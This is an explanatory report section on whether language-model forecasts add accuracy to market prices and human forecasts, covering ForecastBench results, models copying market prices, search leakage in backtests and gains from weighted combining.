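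When the models did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the evidence. If the search results leave out a fact, a second model reading the same results can't supply it, but a second search might. The search services also returned largely different pages. Tao and colleagues' comparison of services doesn't show how much combining forecasts based on different searches would help, since one service may just be better than another. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI forecasters with different evidence avoided herding and made larger revisions to their forecasts than those with identical evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

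Saved search results also avoid a problem with tests on past questions, where later information can leak into the evidence. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had resolved, the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite filters on publication dates. Aitchison and colleagues also gathered evidence for past questions, so their test may have had the same problem. If every model had read the same leaked answer, their forecasts would have looked more alike than in real use.

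### Models that copy the market

Models can also make similar forecasts because they start from the same market price. On the main ForecastBench leaderboard, forecasters can see a price for each market question, dated ten days before their forecast is due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that several models just copy this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of the 122 were identical to them.

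Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 market forecasts on ForecastBench. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The test used the market price on the day the forecast was due, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters had been shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so some entries may have lost only because it reflected later news. In a separate comparison with the older price, about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied that price.

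ForecastBench also ran its own models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Most of the models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price, and their changes to it reduced accuracy on average.

Models chosen for an ensemble from the top of a leaderboard may all be copying the same market price. If three models copy a price of 70%, their average is 70%, and averaging that with the price still gives 70%. According to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), the market price was more accurate than all 130 model versions in the first ForecastBench round, in July 2024, and 14 of the top 15 had seen it. An ensemble of those top models would therefore have consisted mostly of copies of that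 price.

### Adding models to market or human forecasts

A model that forecasts without seeing the price may still improve on it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, took a weighted average of an existing forecast and a model's. As with any two members, the best weight depends on how the gap between the forecasts relates to the existing forecast's error. The largest possible reduction in the Brier score is:

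(average of disagreement × existing forecast's error)² / average squared disagreement

Disagreement is the model's forecast minus the existing one, and error is the existing forecast minus the outcome. Suppose the two forecasts are always 20 percentage points apart, which makes the average squared disagreement 0.04. Suppose also that the average product of disagreement and error is −0.008. The best weight for the model is then 0.2, which lowers the Brier score by 0.0016 compared with the existing forecast alone.

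Real gains from mixing in language models are small. In one study, researchers tested four older models on 4,974 past questions that already had a forecast from a market, a human crowd or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, once those forecasts were corrected for their typical over- or underconfidence. Yet adding the four models improved the corrected forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The models helped more on questions where few people had traded or forecast. When the models were given the existing forecast first, the possible gain from combining fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

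Other tests differ on how much models add to market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the price in a set of heavily traded markets, but combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, was more accurate than either alone. On ForecastBench's market questions, the same system had a Brier score of 0.075, against 0.097 for the price, and adding the price worsened the system's score to 0.079.

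*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* covers 25 ForecastBench rounds up to May 2026. After a correction for small samples, combining a model's forecast with the market price improved the log score by about 0.001, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome by about 0.1%. The gain did not grow with newer models. Adding an individual superforecaster's forecast in the 2024 round improved the score by about 0.09. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in gains was 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters seem to have added more than the models, but how much more is very uncertain. The researchers also develop forecasting systems.

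These results may differ because the existing forecasts differ. Tiwari and colleagues included lightly traded markets and simple statistical forecasts, which leave more for a model to correct. In simulations for *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), where human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.75, adding the AI forecast helped little when the human forecast was precise and more when it was noisy. The ForecastBench analysis also measured one model version at a time, mostly without the web research that the best systems now use. Systems submitted by outside teams, many of which use web research, added about 0.004, but almost all of that came from a single round.

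Combining people and models does not always improve forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and models predicted the success of new ventures before anyone knew the results. No combination of a person and a model that the researchers tested did better than the best individual forecaster. Among combinations of models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and the improvement was slight. Adding weaker models generally made the forecasts worse.

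The benefit of combining people and models could also shrink over time. Peng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jeddi and co-authors, which found that more accurate language models make forecasts more like those of human crowds. People might also copy the models. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would have forecast, but no more than expected from both moving towards the actual outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size, so it can't rule out that some forecasters were already following the models.
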